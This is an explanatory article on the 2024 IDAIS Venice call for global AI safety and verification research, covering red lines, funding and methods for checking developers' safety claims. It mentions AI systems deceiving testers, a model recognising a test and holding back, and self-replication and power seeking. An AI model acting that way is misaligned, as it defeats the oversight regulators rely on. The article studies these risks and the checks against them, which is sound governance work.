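# The 2024 IDAIS Venice Call for Independent Global AI Safety and Verification Research

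## The Venice meeting, its statement and who signed it

In September 2024, more than thirty scientists and policy figures called for independent research into how to make advanced AI safe and how to verify safety claims made by AI developers and, perhaps later, by states. The group included some of the best-known AI researchers in China and the West. They asked governments, philanthropists and others to fund the research. Verifying a claim here means gathering evidence that lets one party confirm it without having to trust the party that made it.

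The call is the last of three proposals in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), or the Venice statement. IDAIS, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, is a series of meetings where Chinese, Western and other scientists discuss catastrophic risks from AI. The Venice meeting was the third. Meetings in Shanghai (2025) and London (2026) have followed, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

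### The dialogues before Venice

Four professors convened the series: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua and a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs the meetings. The forum began as a project of FAR.AI, an American research organisation, and became independent in the second half of 2024, as FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* explains.

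Diplomats call such meetings "track II". *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses the term for dialogues whose participants do not officially represent their governments. This lets people from rival countries speak more freely than negotiators could, but they cannot commit their governments to anything.

The first dialogue took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's summit on AI safety. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the meeting's joint statement in full, with its nineteen signatories. Much of what later appeared in the Venice statement was already there. The signatories called AI safety a global public good and wanted governments to register powerful models and require outside audits of the companies that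 build them. They also wanted "clear red lines" that, if crossed, would lead to the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies.

They did not say where the red lines should run. The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, was an attempt to draw them. A red line is a capability or behaviour that no AI system should ever have, and the 24 people who signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) settled on five, which they described as a list to build on:

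- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should copy or improve itself, or create others of similar ability, without explicit human approval and assistance.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
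- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The lines depend on words like "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", which the signatories did not quantify. They asked instead for methods to make the lines measurable before any system came near them. The line on deception differs from the other four because it concerns whether anyone could find out that a system had crossed them. A system that reliably misled its testers would defeat the tests on which enforcement depends.

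The Beijing signatories put the burden of proof on developers and wanted access to world markets to depend on whether a country's rules passed an international audit. On the second day they took these proposals to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.ai. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials were enthusiastic. The Financial Times, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, interpreted the presence of Chinese officials as tacit endorsement of the forum. The question of how to enforce the red lines remained.

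### The meeting

According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the theme of the Venice meeting was enforcement. The Safe AI Forum partnered with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, and the participants met at the Casa dei Tre Oci, which belongs to the institute's founder, the billionaire Nicolas Berggruen. IDAIS dates the meeting to 5 to 8 September. FAR.AI's release gives 6 to 8 September, which fits better with the three days of sessions that both describe.

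On the first day, the scientists discussed early-warning thresholds, government AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). These discussions led to the consensus statement. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and other policy figures joined on the second day. The scientists presented the statement, and the whole group discussed how to get governments to act on it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who spent a decade at Google, took part remotely, Tobin reported in The New York Times when the statement came out on 16 September.

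### The argument of the statement

The signatories begin by writing that AI systems that match and then surpass human intelligence are likely within decades, and that many experts think them imminent. They warn that losing control of such systems, or using them maliciously, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that the science needed to control them does not yet exist. The statement does not describe how the catastrophe would unfold. That description is in the Beijing red lines, which the statement incorporates by reference.

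A disaster that began with one country's AI system could harm every other country, so no state can protect itself by regulating only its own developers. The signatories conclude that AI safety is a global public good, meaning that it benefits every country, including those that did not pay for it. There is also an economic reason for joint funding, which the signatories do not state. A country that pays for a better way to control AI systems bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, so each country is tempted to wait for the others, and together they spend too little. This reasoning holds only to the extent that countries share what they learn, a condition that the Oxford signatories had stated explicitly and the Venice signatories mostly assume.

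Finally, they ask states to "carve out" safety as an area of academic and technical cooperation, apart from the wider contest over AI capabilities. The two may be hard to separate. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who was not at the meeting, told Tobin that Washington and Beijing each worry that if they "pump the brakes" for safety, the other will "zoom ahead".

How much this matters depends on what a state is asked to do. Publishing research on how to control AI systems slows nobody down, but holding back a model until its developer has shown it to be safe does, and a government that fears falling behind will want to know that its rival is holding back too. Sheehan's point therefore counts against quick agreement on rules, but it is also a good argument for working on verification, since a state would have less to fear from holding back if it could check that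 its rival was doing the same.

The signatories point to past cases in which trusted verification methods let hostile states make specific agreements. Bengio made the same comparison in his interview with Tobin, citing talks between American and Soviet scientists during the Cold War. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, goes further and likens IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 with about thirty scientists and influenced several arms-control treaties. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting. He describes the statement as the first consensus of its kind between scientists of East and West, overlooking the earlier joint statements from Oxford and Beijing. The Pugwash example shows that a meeting of this type can matter, but it is little evidence of how often such meetings do.

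### The three proposals

For emergency preparedness, the signatories want each state to have an authority that registers advanced models, collects incident reports and sets tripwires, which are conditions fixed in advance that trigger a response. An international body would bring these authorities together, see that every state adopts a minimum set of measures, and help plan for a severe incident. Gillian Hadfield, a signatory and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, explained the need to Tobin by asking "who are you going to call?" if someone detected models starting to improve themselves.

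The safety assurance framework applies to developers. States would set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model might be approaching a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but for models above them the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The signatories want more than testing because tests give only a coarse picture of what a model may do, and they note that other safety-critical engineering fields already use safety cases. Outside auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records. For models above the thresholds, states could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks would shut a model down if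 it operated outside the conditions assumed in its safety case.

It is less clear how much a safety case has to prove, because two wordings are in circulation. In the IDAIS text, a safety case is a quantitative analysis "that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe. In the version Gardels printed in Noema, the Berggruen Institute's magazine, it has to show a low probability of harm in a transparent and explainable way. The IDAIS standard depends on agreement among scientists, who disagree a good deal about AI risk. The Noema standard works only if someone can estimate the probability of harm, and doing that for loss of control would require much of the science that is still missing.

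The signatories propose a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds to pay for basic safety research and for secure, privacy-preserving verification methods, so that checking a company's claims does not expose its secrets to competitors. States would first use these methods to confirm a developer's test results and check that the protections promised in its safety case are in place. Later, states might use them to check one another.

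The other two proposals depend on independent verification research, though it looks the most modest of the three. A safety case is a document that a company writes about its own product, so unless a regulator can test its claims, the framework amounts to self-certification. The international body is supposed to hold states to their commitments, perhaps eventually by closing markets to those that fall short. To do that, it needs to know whether a government really enforces its rules and whether it has declared its large training runs. Registration and incident reporting could begin immediately on trust, but the body could not fairly impose penalties without verification.

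The signatories want safety methods developed and validated before the most advanced systems arrive, but they also say that the risks could arrive at any time. If so, verification research may finish too late to help, which is presumably why they put emergency preparedness first and don't tie it to any timetable for the technology.

### Who signed, and who did not

The exact number of signatories is uncertain. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 31 names under the Venice statement. It omits Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the conveners, and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, though both appear as Venice signatories elsewhere.

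The three Turing Award winners, Bengio, Yao and Hinton, drew most of the attention. Two of them had taught or mentored some of the people the statement is meant to restrain. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI could soon be beyond our control*, pointed out that Hinton had taught Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and that Yao had mentored some of China's most successful technology entrepreneurs.

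A little over a third of the signatories worked at Chinese institutions or had served the Chinese state. They came from Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Tobin noted that some of the institutes receive state money and advise the government. Their researchers therefore have access to officials that most Western academics lack, though no authority to speak for those officials. The best-connected Chinese signatory was probably Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Western signatories included Robinson and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of California's supreme court.

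Singapore came closest to official participation. Ong Chen Hui signed as assistant chief executive of the state agency that regulates media and the digital sector, and Kwok-Yan Lam signed as head of the country's AI safety institute. Two signatories worked for companies that build large AI models: Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, and Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese firm Zhipu AI. Company representation was slightly weaker than at the Beijing meeting, where Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research had both signed. Six more signatories were staff of the Safe AI Forum, FAR.AI and the Berggruen Institute, the organisations behind the event.

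No serving American or Chinese minister signed the statement, and neither did the head of any leading American AI laboratory. Verification depends most on the cooperation of these people, because they control the models, the records and much of the money. The signatories had also accepted an invitation to discuss catastrophic risk, so their consensus does not fairly represent opinion among AI researchers.

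The document is not binding. It mostly uses "should", and often only "could" where it concerns state power. After the Beijing meeting, AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI, observed that Zhipu and ByteDance had not committed to any concrete safety measures when their executives signed, because the text contained no binding requirements. The same is true of Anthropic and Zhipu in Venice.

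IDAIS statements can influence governments without binding them, and two sources claim that they have. In FAR.AI's release, Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the results of IDAIS as a reference in making policy, but Zhang named no specific policy and, as a convener, is hardly neutral. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, credits the Oxford and Beijing statements with informing official negotiations. This is better evidence for the influence of the series as a whole than for the influence of what Venice added, a plan to fund and develop verification.

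## The proposed research funds: who pays, how much, and independent of whom

The Venice signatories expected their proposed Global AI Safety and Verification Funds to support verification methods such as independent audits, software that keeps audit trails, and mechanisms on AI chips. They also wanted researchers from different countries to develop the methods together and try to break them, so that all sides could trust the result.

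The proposal is short and leaves most practical matters open. The signatories did not say who would run the funds, who would choose the grants or when funding should begin. They also did not say how contributors should divide the cost, or how much should go to verification rather than to other safety research. A consensus statement is easier to sign without such details. But the choice of grants matters, because whoever picks the projects also decides which kinds of claims outsiders will learn to check.

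### Why countries might pay together

The signatories want a wide range of governments and philanthropists to pay, so that the researchers do not answer to any one of them. They do not mention the economic reason for having many funders, which is that each country is tempted to leave the cost to the others.

Suppose a research programme costs $100 million and would spare each of ten countries $30 million in expected losses. Together they would save $300 million, but no country would fund the programme alone, since it would spend $100 million to save $30 million. If all ten split the cost, each would pay $10 million and come out $20 million ahead. But each would do better still if the other nine paid, so a purely voluntary fund will probably be too small. Contributors could address this by making their pledges binding or conditional on the pledges of others, but the Venice proposal includes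 neither measure.

The example treats all countries as equal, which makes the argument look stronger than it is. A country that expected more than a third of the total benefit would find it worthwhile to fund the programme alone. The United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, may be in that position for some safety research.

Verification is different because both sides need to trust the method. If the United States alone paid for a way to check Chinese data centres, China could use it for free but would have little reason to believe the results. Joint funding would give the method credibility that neither government could give it alone. This is probably the better argument for a common fund, and it applies even to countries rich enough to do the research themselves.

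### A third, or a significant fraction

The two published wordings of the statement also differ on the funding target. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the IDAIS text in which the funds should "scale to a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development (R&D). In the version that Gardels printed in Noema, they are "independent funds" that should eventually reach a third of AI R&D. Governments would be easier to hold to the target of a third, because almost any large sum could pass for a significant fraction.

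The one-third figure predates the Venice meeting. In the Oxford statement of October 2023, which CHAI published, the signatories asked leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI R&D to safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The Beijing signatories repeated the figure in March 2024, when they called on developers and government funders to invest at least a third of their AI R&D budgets in safety.

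The Oxford and Beijing targets, however, applied to each organisation's own budget. A company could meet them by expanding its in-house safety team, without funding anyone outside. That spending would not count towards the Venice target, which applies to funds for independent research. The Venice signatories did not explain whether companies should also continue their internal spending, and none of the three statements argues for a third rather than, say, a tenth. The earlier targets also depend heavily on what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company could report the whole cost as safety research.

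Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $9.74 billion on R&D in the first half of 2026, more than drug makers such as Merck and Eli Lilly, according to a chart in the trade magazine R&D World. A third of this, about $3.25 billion, gives an idea of the sums involved. The R&D figure is plausible given the company's accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the same half-year. This implies costs of about $17 billion, of which R&D would be 57%.

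Some of the larger figures in Anthropic's securities filing are easy to mistake for R&D spending. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the third quarter and spending commitments of about $895.4 billion. The expenses cover the whole business, including the cost of serving customers. The commitments are mostly promises to pay for computing capacity and infrastructure over many years. A third of the commitments would be nearly $300 billion, but the Venice target does not apply to them.

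### Company money

The signatories also gave two lists of funders. In the summary of the proposal, governments and philanthropists provide the money, expressly to keep the research independent. The detailed section adds "corporations and experts". Since the sentence that adds them is about funds, it most naturally means that companies may pay into them. But its verb is "enable", and experts would presumably offer knowledge rather than money, so the signatories may have wanted access and advice from companies more than money.

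There are good reasons to let AI developers fund this research. They have far more money to spend on AI research than most philanthropists, and they create the risks that the research is supposed to reduce. They also control the models, chips and data centres on which any verification method eventually has to work. An academic group can develop a way of confirming test results on a small open model, but it later needs to try the method on a system like those that companies sell.

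A funder can influence research without falsifying anything. It can support topics that do not threaten it, and researchers who hope for another grant may soften unwelcome findings or avoid looking for them. Verification research is unusually vulnerable to this influence because a successful project gives outsiders a tool for detecting the funder's false claims. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. That is a stricter rule than the detailed section would impose on the funds.

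A joint call for research proposals from June 2026 is a useful test of how company money works in practice. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered researchers worldwide up to $10 million, in grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million. The foundation is a charity, and ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public funder. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supported the call. Applications closed on 9 August, and the foundation expected to announce the awards in the autumn.

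The mix of a government agency, philanthropists and a developer is close to what the detailed section of the Venice statement describes, though on a tiny scale and without China. The foundation's reasoning is similar too, as it expects market forces to solve some problems and wants to pay for work on the rest. The funding is for research on the risks that arise when many AI agents, deployed by different companies and people, interact. Applicants could propose test environments, studies of how networks of agents fail, stress tests of the protocols agents use to identify themselves, or ways to monitor agents after release.

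None of these topics centres on checking what Google DeepMind, or any other developer, claims about its own models. The Cooperative AI Foundation exists to study how AI systems cooperate and would probably have chosen the same subject without Google, though a sceptic would expect this omission from a call that a developer helps to back. The foundation did not say in its announcement who would select the grants or how much each partner would pay, and those two facts would be better evidence of the call's independence than the list of topics.

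Excluding companies would not solve the problem, because philanthropic money often comes from the same industry. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, used to run Google. Nolan reports that Anthropic's costs in the third quarter of 2026 included $2 billion for matching its employees' donations. If some of this money reaches safety researchers, it will count as philanthropy, even though its value depends on the success of an AI developer.

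A better safeguard may be to have companies pay for the research without letting them decide who receives grants. Governments could charge every large developer a fixed levy and give the proceeds to a fund with no company representatives on its grant committee. They could also require developers by law to give researchers access, as the Venice signatories wanted for auditors, so that researchers would not depend on a company's goodwill. The signatories did not propose a levy, but it would reconcile their two lists of funders fairly well.

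### Funding since Venice

No fund of the proposed kind appears to exist as of December 2026. China and Western governments do not pay into a common fund, and no fund has a budget tied to the world's AI R&D. Separate programmes exist, but their funders do not present them as responses to the Venice statement.

The funding call closest in subject is Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which closed on 6 June, probably in 2025. Longview advises donors on catastrophic risks. It expected to award $2 million to $10 million for research on features in or attached to AI chips that would make it easier to verify how owners use the chips. It wanted prototypes, tamper-resistant enclosures, attempts to break the devices, and workshops. It was also considering a new research organisation to build a more flexible mechanism, and suggested a starting grant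 of $2 million to $10 million, which could have used up the entire budget.

Longview had two main political uses in mind for the mechanisms: helping the United States enforce its export controls on AI chips, and helping the United States and China verify a treaty against an AI arms race. The first use could undermine the second, because a Chinese official who learns that a device is useful for keeping chips out of China has reason to doubt that it is a neutral instrument of arms control. Longview acknowledged that fear of hidden backdoors could be a serious barrier to trust, but it did not prioritize direct work on detecting them, offering instead to fund surveys and position papers on the problem. It accepted applicants from all countries and strongly preferred open-source results, which helps, but even research that is fully independent of AI companies can look partisan to a rival state.

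Britain has put more money into a related problem through ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million to enable AI agents to coordinate, negotiate and verify things with one another securely. It funds open-source tools, basic research, including three research centres, and a public testing ground due to open in early 2027. Its work on verifiable reporting and the formal study of AI security could help with checking developers, but the programme is mainly about whether agents can trust one another, not whether a regulator can trust a company. It is also a national programme, and ARIA hopes it will anchor these fields in the UK. No government appears to have set up a dedicated fund for verifying the safety claims of developers or other states.

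These programmes are far smaller than the one-third target. A third of each $1 billion of R&D spending is about $333 million, or 33 times the top of Longview's range, and a third of Anthropic's R&D spending for half a year is about 325 times the top. These ratios compare the target with a single call and leave out developers' own safety research. But the upper limits of Longview's call, the joint call and Scaling Trust add up to less than $100 million, most of it for work on AI agents.

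Researchers could not sensibly spend a third of R&D straight away. At $300,000 each, $3.25 billion would pay for almost 11,000 projects, and there are probably far fewer teams able to do them. Experiments on the largest models could cost more per project, and both versions of the Venice text allow for gradual growth. The shortage of trained people is therefore a reason to start with a small common fund, but it hardly explains why there isn't one yet.

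There has been more progress in agreeing on what to study than on who should pay for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, following a meeting that Singapore organised in May. Six Venice signatories sat on the fourteen-member steering committee: Bengio, Russell, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Dawn Song and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua. Contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, all in a personal capacity. The contributors hoped that the agenda would "inform research funding", but it has no fund of its own.

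Casper and Mindermann write that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. They argue that rivals can share much safety research without losing much competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety, and they include certain verification mechanisms among the areas of mutual interest. They make an exception for sensitive intellectual property. This exception matters a lot for verification, because the evidence that would confirm a developer's claim is often in the model weights, test questions and training records that the developer least wants to reveal.

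## How outsiders could check a developer's safety claims

The Venice signatories wanted states to be able to check a developer's evaluation results and whether the protections in its safety case are in place. Good results alone would not satisfy them, because tests are coarse and, as IDAIS warns, systems may behave unpredictably once they interact with users and other AI systems.

A safety test can miss rare failures. If a model refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test, the tester can be 95% confident only that it complies with fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such requests. If users sent it 100,000 of them a month, there could still be nearly 100 failures. The estimate also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but attackers will look for requests that the testers did not think of.

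### What the developer would have to show

Suppose a developer gives its new model 100 hacking tasks and reports that it solved 15. The safety case sets the danger threshold at 20, and promises a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. An outsider who wants to rely on this needs evidence on four points:

- Same model: customers are using the model that took the test.
- Honest run: the test ran as described, with the stated tasks, tools and scoring.
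- No selection: the developer did not run the test many times and report the most reassuring score.
- Safeguards on: the filter is running on all the traffic it is supposed to cover.

It is easy to overlook that a developer could run a test several times and publish only the lowest score. Suppose the model has a one-in-five chance of solving each task, which puts it exactly at the threshold. It would still score 15 or lower in about 13% of runs. A developer that ran the test ten times would have about a 75% chance of getting at least one such score, and could publish it without falsifying anything.

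Much of this evidence is in material that the developer wants to keep secret. The tester also needs to keep its test tasks secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model on them. In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, held a workshop in San Francisco on methods that protect both sides' secrets, called AViD (Assurance and Verification of AI Development), for more than 100 researchers and engineers. FAR.AI's account, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), does not link the event to the Venice statement, though they cover nearly the same subject.

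### What each method can establish

| Method | Same model | Honest run | No selection | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Partly | Yes, if the auditor reruns the test | Partly, from records and interviews | At the time of the audit |
| Tamper-evident log | If entries identify the model | Partly | Only among logged runs | If it covers the filter |
| Secure enclave | Yes | Yes | No | If the filter runs inside |
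| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | For the model's replies | No | Only with a separate proof |
| Repeated computation | Yes | For the model's replies | No | Only if it includes the filter |

An audit can check more than other methods can because an auditor can ask questions. An auditor can rerun the hacking tasks, read the team's messages about earlier runs, and ask an engineer whether anyone switches the filter off for large customers. An audit also reveals the most to outsiders, takes weeks of skilled work, and mostly describes the system as it was at the time. A developer can deceive an auditor by withholding a document the auditor doesn't know exists.

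A tamper-evident log makes it hard to hide a bad test run afterwards. Each entry contains a short fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry would change every later fingerprint. If the developer regularly sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider, it cannot run a test ten times and quietly delete nine of the runs. This takes very little effort and reveals almost nothing until someone opens the log. But the log cannot show tests run on a machine that does not write to it. The workshop programme *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) lists the same problem for training records among its open questions. Registering the test in advance and counting only the first run would help, though the developer could still run the test in secret beforehand.

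A secure enclave is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip measures the software and model loaded into it and signs the result, so an outsider can confirm what is running. This suits the hacking test because the secret model and the secret tasks can both be loaded into the enclave, and only the score has to leave it. Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, which builds privacy software, described confidential audits of this general type at AViD.

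The outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer and its handling of the signing keys. Enclaves also offer limited protection against skilled physical attacks, which is a serious gap when the developer owns the building. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that current enclaves are typically impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

A conceptually simpler method is for a trusted party to run the same model on the same inputs and compare the outputs with the developer's. Checking a sample is usually enough. If the developer had answered 5% of requests with a different model, there would be a more than 99% chance that 100 randomly chosen replies included at least one from that model.

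Checking a computation by repeating it is difficult because honest runs also differ. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. Custom software can remove some of this variation but reduces speed by about 20%. At AViD, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with the problem. But whoever repeats the computation needs the model's weights, so checking a secret model would require an enclave or a facility that both sides trust.

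A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to avoid handing over the weights. The proof shows mathematically that a computation is correct without revealing anything about its secret inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without disclosing them, and can then prove that those weights produced a given reply. If the proofs for test replies and customer replies use the same commitment, the same model produced both.

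Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. The time needed to prove one token (a word or part of a word) for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has fallen from an hour to 1.5 seconds in three years. Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described this work at AViD. FAR.AI judged that real-time proofs for leading models were increasingly plausible "in coming years".

Less than six months later, Rinberg, by then at Anthropic, released a much faster prototype called FlashProve with colleagues there and at several universities and companies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference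 prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a single Nvidia H100 chip proved about 110 tokens per second, using 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. At that speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours.

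If the 100 hacking tasks produced a million tokens, and the speed stayed the same for long transcripts, one chip could prove the whole test in about two and a half hours. Proving every reply to every customer would multiply the developer's computing bill by more than 70. The method already looks affordable for tests and random spot checks, but not for all traffic.

Pogorelec writes that FlashProve is still a prototype and that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match. The proofs also cover only the model. Switching off the filter leaves the weights unchanged, so the developer would have to prove separately that each request passed through it. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes extending the technique to training to verify how much computation a developer used.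 Many rules rely on that amount to determine which models need oversight.

### A correct run of a poor test

Even if all of this works, and a regulator knows for certain that the deployed model solved 15 of the 100 tasks in a single honest run and that the filter is on, the model could still be dangerous. The tasks may leave out the kind of attack it is best at. The developer may have given it poor tools or too little time, so a determined criminal would get more out of it. The model may have recognised the test and held back, which is the sort of deception the Beijing red lines forbid. The threshold of 20 was also a judgement, which could be wrong.

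Cryptography cannot show whether a test is any good, because a proof that the test ran correctly is just as valid when the test is worthless. This is a strong reason to keep human auditors even if the technical methods become cheap. Auditors could rely on the proof to establish how the test was run and spend their time judging its quality.

### What outside evaluators see in practice

Outside checks still depend mainly on people and on what the developer lets them see. Before Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos 5.1, the independent evaluator METR assessed the model's ability to do AI research. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten working days of access to run a few tests of its own. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR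 approved the final text. In the hacking example, this kind of check would be closer to reviewing the reported score than to rerunning the tasks.

METR got much deeper access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors could reach danger thresholds before safeguards are ready. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the study and held about fifteen interviews. They also saw internal data on training and benchmark scores for internal models. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

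METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is about safety as well as commercial interest, since a report that helped rivals catch up could intensify the race between developers. Readers cannot judge how much each motive counted.

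METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but have to trust METR about its contents. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the loss worse because a second opinion is most useful when the evidence is ambiguous.

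Zero-knowledge proofs suit exact claims, such as a test score. METR had to weigh interviews, forecasts and incomplete data, so a proof would not have solved this problem.

Redaction on this scale is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, contains almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. Deep access also let METR disagree with Anthropic in public. METR read the private version of the company's August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

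### Who chooses the auditor

On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to dates for carrying out an accord they had signed with the White House in September. By 31 December, each is due to have set up a team of its own and engaged an outside auditor to keep watch on the safety of its models, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each is also to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the same date.

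The companies hire the auditors, which implies that they choose and pay them. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding", and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the commitments Stan lists specifies what an auditor may see. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract that gives its auditor far less access than the Venice signatories wanted.

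Letting developers choose their auditors also creates the same selection problem as the hacking test. A company that can pick the most lenient of ten auditors gains much the same advantage as one that can pick the best of ten test runs. Auditors who want another contract face the same pressure as researchers who want another grant.

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh call for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, oversee them and assign them to developers. Companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this with the auditing of public companies, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the auditors. They exaggerate when they write that AI safety claims still rest "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on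 vendors that companies select, since the British government's AI Security Institute also evaluates models. But they are right that companies have a conflict of interest when they evaluate themselves or choose their evaluators, and having the clearinghouse assign auditors would remove much of it.

The clearinghouse has a political weakness, which the proposal partly acknowledges. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence, and therefore wants private auditors to do the technical work. But a federal body would still decide who may audit which developers, so the same influence could enter there. A more immediate problem is that developers opt in by paying a fee, so one that expects an unfavourable audit can stay out unless Congress, insurers or large customers make an accredited audit a condition of something it wants.

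## How states could check each other's compliance with agreements on AI

A government can order its own companies to let an auditor in, but it has no such power over a rival government, which may be helping its developers hide something. The Venice signatories therefore treated checks between states as a later stage.

### The argument from arms control

The signatories assume that states will accept limits on a powerful technology only if they can detect cheating, and they believe that trusted verification has made such agreements possible before. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which Gardels lists among the achievements of the Pugwash conferences, fits this argument well. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect one another's explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests, largely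 because the seismic instruments of the time could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake and the superpowers could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. Public alarm about radioactive fallout also pushed them towards a treaty, so the ability to verify compliance was not the treaty's only cause.

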